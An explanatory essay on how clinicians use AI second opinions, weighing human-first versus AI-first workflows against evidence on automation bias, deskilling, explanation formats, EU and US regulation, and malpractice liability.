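People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Average trust and willingness to use the system were also slightly lower with the forcing designs, but not significantly. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose its software by satisfaction survey could easily choose the design that protects patients least.

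Forcing also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among the others, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. On the easier question of which ingredient to remove, both groups gained about the same. The participants were lay people earning $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and professionals may respond differently.

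The three designs have different weaknesses. A locked first answer should preserve the record but still let the user change her mind, and the software needs to make that clear. A radiologist who thinks a revision will count against her has another reason to keep a wrong answer.

How much a delay slows the work depends on how long the task takes. German radiologists spent a median of 30 seconds on mammography examinations with no tag or alert. A 30-second delay from when the images opened would keep them waiting in half of these examinations. A delay also can't ensure that anyone uses the time to think.

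Giving advice only on request takes the least time, and it may avoid the irritation that unsolicited contradiction can cause. It suits doctors who know when they are unsure. But a doctor who confidently misses a fracture has no reason to ask for advice, so this design gives up the main advantage of an automatic second opinion, which is catching errors the doctor doesn't suspect.

### Linear sequential unmasking

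Forensic science has the most developed procedure for recording a judgement before the expert sees information that could bias it. Examiners need such a procedure to guard against mistakes like the FBI's in 2004, when its examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, after a computer search had listed him as a candidate. A 2006 review by the US Justice Department's Inspector General found that once the examiners had noticed the real similarities between the prints, they began to see details of Mayfield's print in the Madrid print that were not there.

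Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed linear sequential unmasking in 2015 to prevent this kind of circular reasoning. For a fingerprint, it works roughly like this:

1. The laboratory withholds information that the examiner doesn't need, such as a suspect's confession.
2. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene without seeing the suspect's. She records its features, whether it is clear enough to compare, and how confident she is.
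3. She then receives the suspect's print and compares the two.
4. She may revise her description of the first print, but only within limits, and the original description stays on file with a record of each change.

The limits in the last step apply to her description of the evidence. If she was sure that a ridge ended at a certain point, she shouldn't decide that it forks there because the suspect's does. She can still reach whatever conclusion the comparison supports.

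In 2021, Dror and Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version for expert decisions that don't involve comparing two items. A crime-scene investigator, for instance, would look at the scene and note her first impressions before hearing the police theory. The expanded version orders information by how objective and relevant it is and how strongly it could bias the expert. The expert sees the raw evidence first. Relevant information that could strongly bias her comes later, and irrelevant information can be left out.

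By these criteria, a radiologist should see an AI's verdict on a mammogram late. The verdict is relevant, but it can sway her strongly, and she can't inspect its basis the way she can inspect the image. She might record what she sees in the current images, then look at earlier ones, then see the AI's marks and finally its score. Few screening programmes could manage all these steps for every woman. Two steps would be more realistic, with the longer sequence kept for cases in which the first answers conflict.

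The forensic procedure suggests recording observations as well as a verdict. If a radiologist has written "8 mm shadow, smooth edge, probably harmless" and the AI then calls it suspicious, she can change "probably harmless" without embarrassment. But if she also changes "smooth" to "irregular", the record shows that the AI's opinion may have altered what she thinks she sees.

Much of the evidence cited for the procedure shows that context influences examiners, but not how many errors the procedure prevents. The procedure also requires somebody to control what the examiner sees, which is difficult in a small laboratory. With an AI output, software can control this automatically.

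### Evidence without a verdict

An AI can also help without giving an answer. It might measure a nodule, list the findings for and against pneumonia, or retrieve similar cases with known outcomes. The professional then has no answer to copy and must work out what the evidence means.

Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina compared ways of presenting AI advice to lay people making decisions about nutrition in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022). People made better decisions when they saw a recommendation with an explanation, whether it came before or after their own choice, but they learned nothing that helped them later. When they saw only the explanation and had to reach the answer themselves, they made better decisions and also learned. Answering before seeing the recommendation did not produce learning, which is a problem for the human-first workflow.

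Evidence alone can still reveal the software's conclusion. If it retrieves three similar mammograms and all three women had cancer, the radiologist can tell that the result points to cancer. Showing the closest cases both with and without cancer would reveal less, but it would also hide how strongly the evidence favours one side.

### Stated uncertainty and the 2026 nudge trial

A doctor who can tell which of an AI's answers are uncertain knows which ones to check most carefully. In Buçinca's experiment, however, people did no better with a simple design that displayed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain than with the other simple design.

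A trial with physicians had a more encouraging result. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations when they wished, but the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half also received a nudge that combined a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests with a rating of the current recommendation, shown with a coloured signal.

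Three language models supplied the rating. Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial, lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The signal was red if their average confidence in the recommendation was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy was 90%, an average confidence of 85% would be red and 95% would be orange.

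Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That average covers all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the nudge helped them reject flawed recommendations, use sound ones, or both. If the nudge made no difference in the three cases with sound recommendations, the gain in the three with flawed ones was about 15 points.

The coloured signal is more than a nudge, because it is itself a second opinion on the first AI. It may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. The researchers had altered the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was partly checking for mistakes it had not made. When a model rates an answer containing its own mistake, it is likely to repeat that mistake, and the other two models may share it. The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the reminder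 of ChatGPT's accuracy contributed.

The nudge also does not preserve an unaided judgement. A hospital could combine the two measures by recording the physician's answer before showing the recommendation with its rating.

### What explanations add

An explanation should let a professional see why the AI reached its answer and notice when the reasons are bad. Whether it does seems to depend heavily on what the explanation contains.

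A 2024 study in *Radiology* compared "local" explanations of AI advice, which put a box around the abnormality, with "global" ones, which showed similar images from earlier cases. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI.

| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
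|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes improved accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was right and reduced it by 2.5 when it was wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, boxes would improve average accuracy with any AI that was right more than a quarter of the time. But neither kind did well as a safeguard against misuse. The boxes didn't help physicians recognise bad advice, and physicians spent less time considering advice that came with a box.

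This seems to conflict with Pesapane and colleagues' finding that radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when they had heatmaps. The reason may be that a box only marks the supposed abnormality, while a heatmap can show that something irrelevant influenced the AI. A less encouraging possibility is that the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original reading, which could have shown radiologists which categories Pesapane's team had altered. When a real AI makes a mistake, the heatmap comes from the same mistaken reading as the answer, so it may not provide that clue.

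Written explanations have the same problem and are more persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

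Step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy the most, by 12.2 percentage points over unaided work and 7.2 points over the plain diagnosis. The ranked list raised it by only 2.5 points, which could have been chance. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still gave it in 63% to 80% of cases. They gave the wrong diagnosis in about 30% of cases when it came with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of others.

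Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, though, because asking GPT-4 to reason this way also changed its answers. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave a plain answer, and 13 when it gave a list, counting only the first item. The figures for wrong advice therefore rest on four cases for step-by-step reasoning and seven for the list, and the cases may have differed in how tempting the wrong answer was. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all formats were right or all were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. On these cases, radiologists were right 96% of the time with the list and 94% with step-by-step reasoning.

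The wrong-advice figures also include any mistakes that the radiologists would have made alone. The study supports showing reasons with a diagnosis, but it is weak evidence that reasons help doctors catch errors. A model's written reasoning also may not describe how it reached its answer. Sánchez (2026) writes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that explanations that software computes after a prediction only approximate what the model did, and that different methods can give contradictory accounts of the same prediction.

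A recorded first judgement could make the AI's explanations more useful. If a doctor has already noted a smooth edge and the AI's reasoning depends on an irregular one, she knows where to look again.

### Warnings and training

The easiest safeguard is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes, but a general warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Listing arguments against an anchor reduced its influence where a warning did not, so software could ask users for one reason the AI might be wrong, though they would have to type more.

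Training didn't prevent harm in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included critically evaluating AI output. They worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

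Physicians given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, and those given sound ones averaged 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three flawed recommendations caused the whole gap, the loss on those cases would be about 28 points. The physicians were free to ignore the AI, so making its advice optional didn't protect them either.

As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained physicians, so it can't show how much training helped. The errors might have done even more damage without it. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. If that is generally true, training should cover how to question any confident second opinion, as well as the weaknesses of machines.

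### Perfunctory first answers

A professional who knows that an AI answer is coming has less reason to work hard on her own answer. She may click "normal" after a glance and wait for the software. The record would then show an independent first judgement that she never really made, and we could learn little from any disagreement with the AI.

Some evidence supports this worry. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography experiment in which readers detected cancers less well when they expected AI support. Six doctors in Everett's AI-second group also didn't follow the instructions, although they knew they were in a trial.

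A form with "normal" already selected encourages doctors to give a token answer. Asking for a finding, its location and a confidence rating instead requires at least some inspection. But a longer form takes more time in every case, including the many in which the doctor was already careful.

A hospital can also check how much effort goes into first answers. It could turn the AI off on some days, tell the radiologists in advance, and compare their accuracy on those days with the accuracy of their first answers on ordinary days. If they do better on the days without AI, they probably try less hard on first answers when they expect its help. Response times are a cruder measure of effort, since a good radiologist can dismiss an easy image in seconds.

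Withholding the AI's output unpredictably might help too. If the software did this in one case in twenty, a radiologist who read 60 examinations a day would read about three without the AI's output, and wouldn't know which until she had given her own answer. Another person would have to review those three, because they would otherwise get no second check.

### Emergencies and real-time guidance

When minutes matter, an early alert can be worth more than an independent judgement. Sánchez describes a trial in four American stroke centres of software that checked brain scans for blocked arteries and alerted the team through a messaging system. Among 243 treated patients, the software shortened the time to the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes. Hiding the alert until a radiologist had completed a form would lose some of that benefit.

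A hospital could let the alert summon the team and move the scan to the front of the queue, but hide the flagged location until the radiologist had taken a first look. She would still know that the software had flagged something, so her judgement wouldn't be fully independent. If recording her first judgement would delay treatment, even with one click, the hospital should skip that step and record that she saw the AI's output first. Without that record, its data would mix assisted and unaided judgements.

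Ordinary time pressure is harder to handle because it affects so many cases. If a clinic forces everyone to wait or type in a first judgement, staff will probably find workarounds. It would do better to keep the strictest procedure for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as surgery, and use a quick entry for the rest.

Some tasks leave no time to record a first answer. During a colonoscopy, the doctor withdraws a camera through the bowel while software marks possible polyps on the live video. The camera would move on before she could record "no polyp here". Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025), in a letter to *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, cite an experiment in which such assistance reduced how far doctors' eyes travelled over the image and made them mistake more normal tissue for polyps. They worry that doctors start looking for the software's marks instead of for polyps.

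AI marks can also make readers more likely to miss cancers that the AI has not marked. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The researchers tested only ten readers and deliberately included many AI errors, but the drop is large. In mammography, a human-first workflow directly addresses this problem, because the reader finishes her own search before she sees the marks.

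For live video, the software could delay each mark by a second or two to give the doctor a chance to spot the polyp herself. But if the camera moved on too quickly, she would have to go back, and a polyp behind a fold can be hard to find again. She could also inspect each section of the bowel first without marks and then with them, but this would lengthen the examination. A simpler option is to leave some examinations entirely unassisted so that she keeps practising her own search.

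### Keeping the skill to judge alone

The long-run argument for an unaided first judgement is that people lose skills they don't practise. A radiologist who always starts from the AI's answer gets practice in checking suggestions but little in finding cancers herself. If she gets worse at finding them, she will also get worse at noticing what the AI has missed and at working when the system fails. In a human-first workflow, she practises on every case.

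The most cited evidence that AI can erode skill comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. In late 2021 they introduced software that detects polyps, then switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

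The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After adjustment for factors including the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. The detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

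But the study was observational, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed, and busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, and no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI.

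The detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3%, higher than without it in the same months but lower than before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unaided group have already become worse through using it. Alternatively, something unrelated to the AI, such as the change in patients, may have lowered both rates.

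Even if AI caused the drop, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have paid less attention on days without the software. The difference matters because attention could recover quickly if the AI were permanently removed, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors call the work hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

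A Japanese study found no such decline in detection without AI after the software was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes the study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and analysed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others stayed about the same. The study was longer than the Polish one, but it covered a single centre, and the team included developers of the software.

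Neither study compared human-first with AI-first work, so neither shows that answering first preserves skill. UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence* describes a framework from a team at UCLA, Tufts and George Washington University. The framework suggests that delayed cues may help doctors maintain their skills, but it doesn't test the idea. In Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments, people who answered first didn't learn from the advice that followed, which is a reason to doubt it. But keeping a skill may take less than acquiring new knowledge, and regular practice might be enough.

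van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter about the Polish study, argue that losing some skills needn't be harmful. Doctors who spend less time watching for polyps may have more attention for cleaning and exposing the bowel wall, or for judging which growths matter. In their view, the danger arises when hospitals don't preserve the skills that people need if the AI fails or misleads them. They recommend scheduled practice without AI and separate monitoring of assisted and unaided performance.

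Monitoring individual doctors in this way would be slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a centre would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and another 820 after it. A department might manage that in a year, but one doctor doing two unaided examinations a week would need almost eight years to complete each set. Radiologists in a human-first workflow record an unaided answer in every case, so a decline would show up much sooner, provided those answers are honest attempts.

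## When the final decision is really the human's

When a hospital promises that a human makes the final decision, it may mean that a professional signs the decision, could have decided otherwise, or judged the case herself. With an AI second opinion, one of these can be true without the others. Without AI, they usually go together, because a radiologist who signs a report has normally read the images and could have written something else.

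### Signing, control and judgement

Signing a decision makes a professional formally answerable for it. She controls the decision if she could have decided otherwise, which requires time, information and authority as well as a reject button. She has judged the case if she has assessed the evidence well enough to have her own grounds for accepting or rejecting the AI's answer.

| What the radiologist does | Signed | Had control | Judged the case |
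|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every AI output after a glance | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Reads the images, records an answer, then finds that the AI agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads the images, overrides the AI and misses a cancer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether the radiologist who approves everything has control depends on her working conditions. If she has five minutes for each case and spends five seconds, she has control and doesn't use it. If her hospital gives her so many cases that she can spend only five seconds on each, she has very little control, even though the software lets her reject any output.

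On a single case, a radiologist who never looked at the images may write the same report as one who read them first, but over many cases their first answers would differ. In the running example, independent readings disagree with the AI in 26% of cases, so a radiologist who really read the images would agree with it on twenty cases in a row only about once in 400 sets of twenty (0.74²⁰ ≈ 0.0024). Final answers reveal less, because a careful radiologist who knows that the AI is usually right may defer to it after every disagreement, and her final answers will then match the AI's as closely as those of someone who never looked.

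The radiologist who overrode the AI and missed a cancer made a decision that was fully her own, and it harmed the patient. Human judgement therefore doesn't guarantee a good decision. An override also doesn't prove that the radiologist judged the case, since one who dislikes the software could dismiss its alerts without looking at the images.

### Blame without control

One argument for protecting the professional's own judgement is that she can't be responsible for a decision without it:

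1. A professional is responsible for a decision only to the extent that she controlled it.
2. To control a decision that an AI has advised on, she must have some way to recognise when the AI is wrong. Permission to reject an answer is of little use to someone who can't tell when to reject it.
3. She can recognise the AI's errors only if she has a view of the case that doesn't simply come from the AI.
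4. Without such a view, she is therefore not fully responsible for the decision, even if she signed it.
5. Anyone who puts the full blame on her is blaming a person who had little control.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls the situation in the last step a "moral crumple zone". The human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technological system, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

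One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error, though managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. They had the authority to override the automatic system but lacked the information to use that authority well.

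The first step of the argument needs a qualification. The argument excuses a radiologist only if someone else took away her chance to judge, and then much of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the schedule or designed the screen. If she had time to read the images and didn't, she is responsible for that choice, just as a drunk driver is responsible for having got drunk even if he had little control at the moment of the crash.

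A professional can meet the third step even if she sees the AI's answer before forming her own. A radiologist who sees the AI's mark, studies the whole image and concludes that the mark is on an old scar has judged the case, although seeing the mark early makes this harder to do well. On this argument, she can therefore be responsible for the decision without a human-first workflow. The argument still supports such a workflow, because recording an answer first makes independent judgement more likely and easier to prove.

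### Relying on a better source

Professionals often rely, responsibly, on sources they can't check. A doctor who receives a potassium level from a laboratory doesn't repeat the measurement, and nobody thinks she has given up responsibility for her patient. If an AI reads X-rays better than she does, relying on it might seem just as responsible.

One reply is that the laboratory answers a narrower question. It reports a potassium level, and the doctor decides what that means for this patient and what to do about it. She can also notice when the result makes no sense. Blood cells that burst in the tube release potassium, so a doctor who sees a dangerously high level in a patient who seems well and has a normal heart tracing will usually order another test. An AI second opinion, by definition, answers the same question as the professional, so if she adopts it without checking it, she may have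 no judgement left to make.

This reply doesn't cover every case. A family doctor often acts on a radiologist's report of an X-ray that she couldn't read well herself, and the report answers exactly the question she asked. She can reasonably rely on it because the radiologist is trained, supervised and accountable for it. Similarly, a laboratory has to calibrate its machines and answer for its results.

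So a doctor can responsibly rely on an AI, but she is then responsible for that choice, and someone else, perhaps the hospital that tested the system or the company that made it, has to answer for the quality of its output. If neither accepts that responsibility and the doctor's signature is supposed to cover everything, she is in a moral crumple zone. The comparison with a laboratory also gives hospitals a reason to be honest about who decided, since nobody describes a potassium level as the doctor's own judgement.

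### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. Article 14 has no matching warning about disuse, although disuse was the more common error in Cabitza's six medical studies.

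*Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act focuses too much on AI providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn radiologists about automation bias, but it can't stop a hospital from giving them too many images to read. Awareness is also hard to enforce, and the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that it offers limited protection.

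Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Even this workflow is AI-first, because both people check a match the system has already produced. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum when EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

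None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that Cooley (2026) dates to 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include helping judges research and interpret facts and law. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

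Medical AI may never come under Article 14 directly. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a pending proposal to reform medical device law would mean the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale prin proceduri* reports that the European Parliament's public health committee supports removing duplicate requirements, but also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

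The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent.

A human signature may not be enough to take a decision outside Article 22. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA only calculated the scores, and banks decided whether to lend, but a low score led to a refusal in almost every case.

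The ruling concerned credit, and courts may treat hospitals differently. But by the same reasoning, a clinic whose doctors approve nearly every AI output would struggle to claim that the doctors make the decisions. High agreement could also mean that the doctors judged each case themselves and reached the same answers. Records of their initial judgements would help a court tell which had happened.

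In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Under guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised in January 2026, one condition is that a professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. The guidance doesn't require her to do this review, or to form her own view first. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption, so the FDA regulates mammography AI as a device.

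None of these rules requires either the human or the AI to judge first. Article 14 and the FDA guidance mainly concern what a professional is able to do, while the SCHUFA ruling concerns how much influence a score has in practice. The approval of an individual product can specify the order. In 1998 the FDA approved ImageChecker, an early program for mammograms, to mark suspicious areas after the radiologist had finished an initial reading. It has since cleared other products for use during the reading.

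### How jurors judge the order

Jurors seem to care about the order even though these laws don't prescribe one. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. Participants read about radiologists who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. These are the results for the brain bleed:

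| What the participants read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants saw its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The error rate in the third row was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks people expect AI to be perfect and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it isn't. Alternatively, a low error rate may have made the bleed seem hard to find, since even a good system had missed it.

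If the AI found the bleed, a more relevant figure is how often its alerts are false. In one of the earlier screening examples, only one safety-net alert in 13 was right. A radiologist who dismissed all 13 would have been right 12 times, but only the one she got wrong could lead to a lawsuit over a missed cancer. Jurors who don't know about the 12 false alarms can easily conclude that she ignored an obvious warning.

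This gives radiologists a reason to follow the AI even when they think it is wrong. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Grayson Baird, a co-author, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He points out that when radiologists defer for this reason, patients face anxiety and further tests. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier study by Tobia and colleagues, which found the jury pool surprisingly favourable to the use of AI in precision medicine. Together, these results suggest that agreeing with the AI is often legally safer.

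Recording an answer first may reduce this pressure. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) gave 282 people a similar case, in which the AI correctly flagged a brain scan but the radiologist saw no bleeding. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found that he had failed in his duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when he had read it both before and after. The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 33.

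The 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment without AI. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that participants penalised doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp an AI finding. That explanation doesn't fit, because the radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions. Participants may have thought that he was careless to look only once, or that a view formed before the alert was more sincere. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the radiologist who judged the scan before seeing the AI's result also read it twice. To separate them, a third group could read about a radiologist who looked twice, both times after seeing the AI's result.

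The results also come from people who read a short description on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too.

### What patients trust

Patients also seem to prefer a doctor who judges first, at least when the AI suggests a diagnosis. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments in Germany. Participants imagined being the patient in four eye consultations and rated their trust in the doctor's decisions from 1 to 7.

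The first experiment, with 489 people, varied what the AI did. When it only highlighted features in retinal images, average trust was 5.37, about the same as without AI (5.28). When it also suggested a diagnosis, trust fell to 5.00. Some participants wrote, without being asked about order, that the doctor should state a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

The second experiment, with 570 people, tested that preference:

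| What the AI does | Doctor sees the output during the assessment | Doctor sees the output after her own assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights features | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| Also suggests a diagnosis | 4.87 | 5.35 |

Without AI, average trust was 5.17. Whether the doctor saw the AI's output during or after her assessment changed trust by about half a point when the AI suggested a diagnosis and barely at all when it only highlighted features. This makes sense if participants worried that a suggested diagnosis would sway the doctor. The timing had less effect on their willingness to follow her advice. With a suggested diagnosis, willingness was 5.38 when she saw the output during her assessment and 5.67 when she saw it afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant.

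Most participants were part-time students, with an average age of about 25, and none was ill. The descriptions also left out whether the AI agreed with the doctor. A real patient who hears that the AI disagreed with the doctor may care more about that than about which of them gave an opinion first.

Patients don't know whether a doctor formed her view before seeing the AI's output unless somebody tells them. In the experiment, the doctor told them her assessment before she looked at the output. Saying it aloud may increase trust, but it also makes the assessment more awkward to correct. Penda Health moved its checks earlier in the visit to avoid this problem. A doctor could instead tell the patient that she has recorded her own view and will now compare it with the AI's. This would show that she had reached her view independently, without committing her publicly to an answer.

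Trust doesn't show that a doctor judged the case well, though. A doctor who announces a careless diagnosis and then copies the AI might earn as much trust as one who examined the images thoroughly.

### A stored first judgement as evidence

A stored initial judgement can help a professional after a patient has come to harm, but it can also help the people suing her. Which it does depends on what happened after she recorded it:

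| What happened | How the record may help her | How it may hurt her |
|---|---|---|
| She kept a wrong answer against correct advice | It shows that she read the images before the AI's alert | It shows that she had two chances to find the problem |
| She dropped a right answer for wrong advice | It shows that the AI's advice contributed to the error | It shows that she had the right answer and abandoned it |
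| She and the AI made the same mistake | It shows that she didn't copy the AI, and suggests a hard case | It shows that she made the mistake without the AI's influence |

The case in which she dropped a right answer is probably the most awkward for her. Without the record, a court would see only that she and the AI were both wrong, and might conclude that nobody could have known better. The record shows that her first answer was right. But it also gives her, or her insurer, evidence that the software misled her, which could shift some of the blame to its maker.

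A radiologist's first answer can show that she looked and had a reason if it describes what she saw. But a record that she clicked "normal" two seconds after the images opened could show that she didn't look properly. A hospital that adopts double reading only to impress jurors may therefore collect a lot of evidence against its own staff.

Managers can use the records too. If a hospital ranks radiologists by how often they change their first answers, some will stop changing them, and others will record vague first answers that fit whatever the AI says. Both would make the records less useful for finding misuse and disuse. A hospital could reduce this risk by using the records to study the workflow and giving managers only group figures, except when someone's first answers raise a serious safety concern.

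The hospital can't promise to keep radiologists' first answers completely secret. US law protects some reports that hospitals make to patient safety organisations, but not a patient's original medical record. Radiologists should therefore know before they start who can see their first answers, how long the hospital keeps them, and whether a lawyer could obtain them.

### When the AI alone would do better

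The strongest objection to giving humans the final say is that it can make decisions worse. In Everett's trial, the model alone scored slightly higher than the doctors who used it. In the earlier worked example with an AI that was right 95% of the time, doctors who answered first ended up right 89.1% of the time, so their final say would add 59 wrong answers in every 1,000 cases. A patient harmed by one of those errors gains little from knowing that a human made the decision. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

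People who defend giving the doctor the final say can reply that she often knows things the AI doesn't, such as the patient's history or what earlier images showed. But that knowledge helps only if she limits her overrides to cases where it matters.

Suppose that in 4% of cases a professional knows something important that the AI lacks, and that in those cases she is right 90% of the time and the AI 50%. Deciding those cases herself raises accuracy by 0.04 × (90 − 50) = 1.6 percentage points. If she also overrides the AI in another 5% of cases because she reads the image differently, and the AI is right in 70% of those, she loses 0.05 × (70 − 30) = 2 points, so she would do better to override less often.

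A hospital can also give the AI more context, as it already can with earlier images and test results. Some information is harder to pass on, such as how ill a patient looks, or whether he would rather live with a symptom than risk an operation. The best treatment also depends on his wishes, so a more accurate diagnosis isn't enough to determine it. The argument that the professional has context the AI lacks is therefore stronger for treatment decisions than for a narrow question about an image.

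Another reply is that somebody must be accountable. Patients need a person who can explain a decision, and the threat of a lawsuit or of losing their licence gives professionals a reason to be careful. But accountability doesn't require a doctor to decide every case. A hospital can answer for an automated system if it has the power to test, change or withdraw it, as it does for its laboratory machines. Giving a doctor the final say mainly so that there is someone to blame would put her in a "moral crumple zone", where she takes the blame for failures she had little control over, and the patient would get a less accurate decision.

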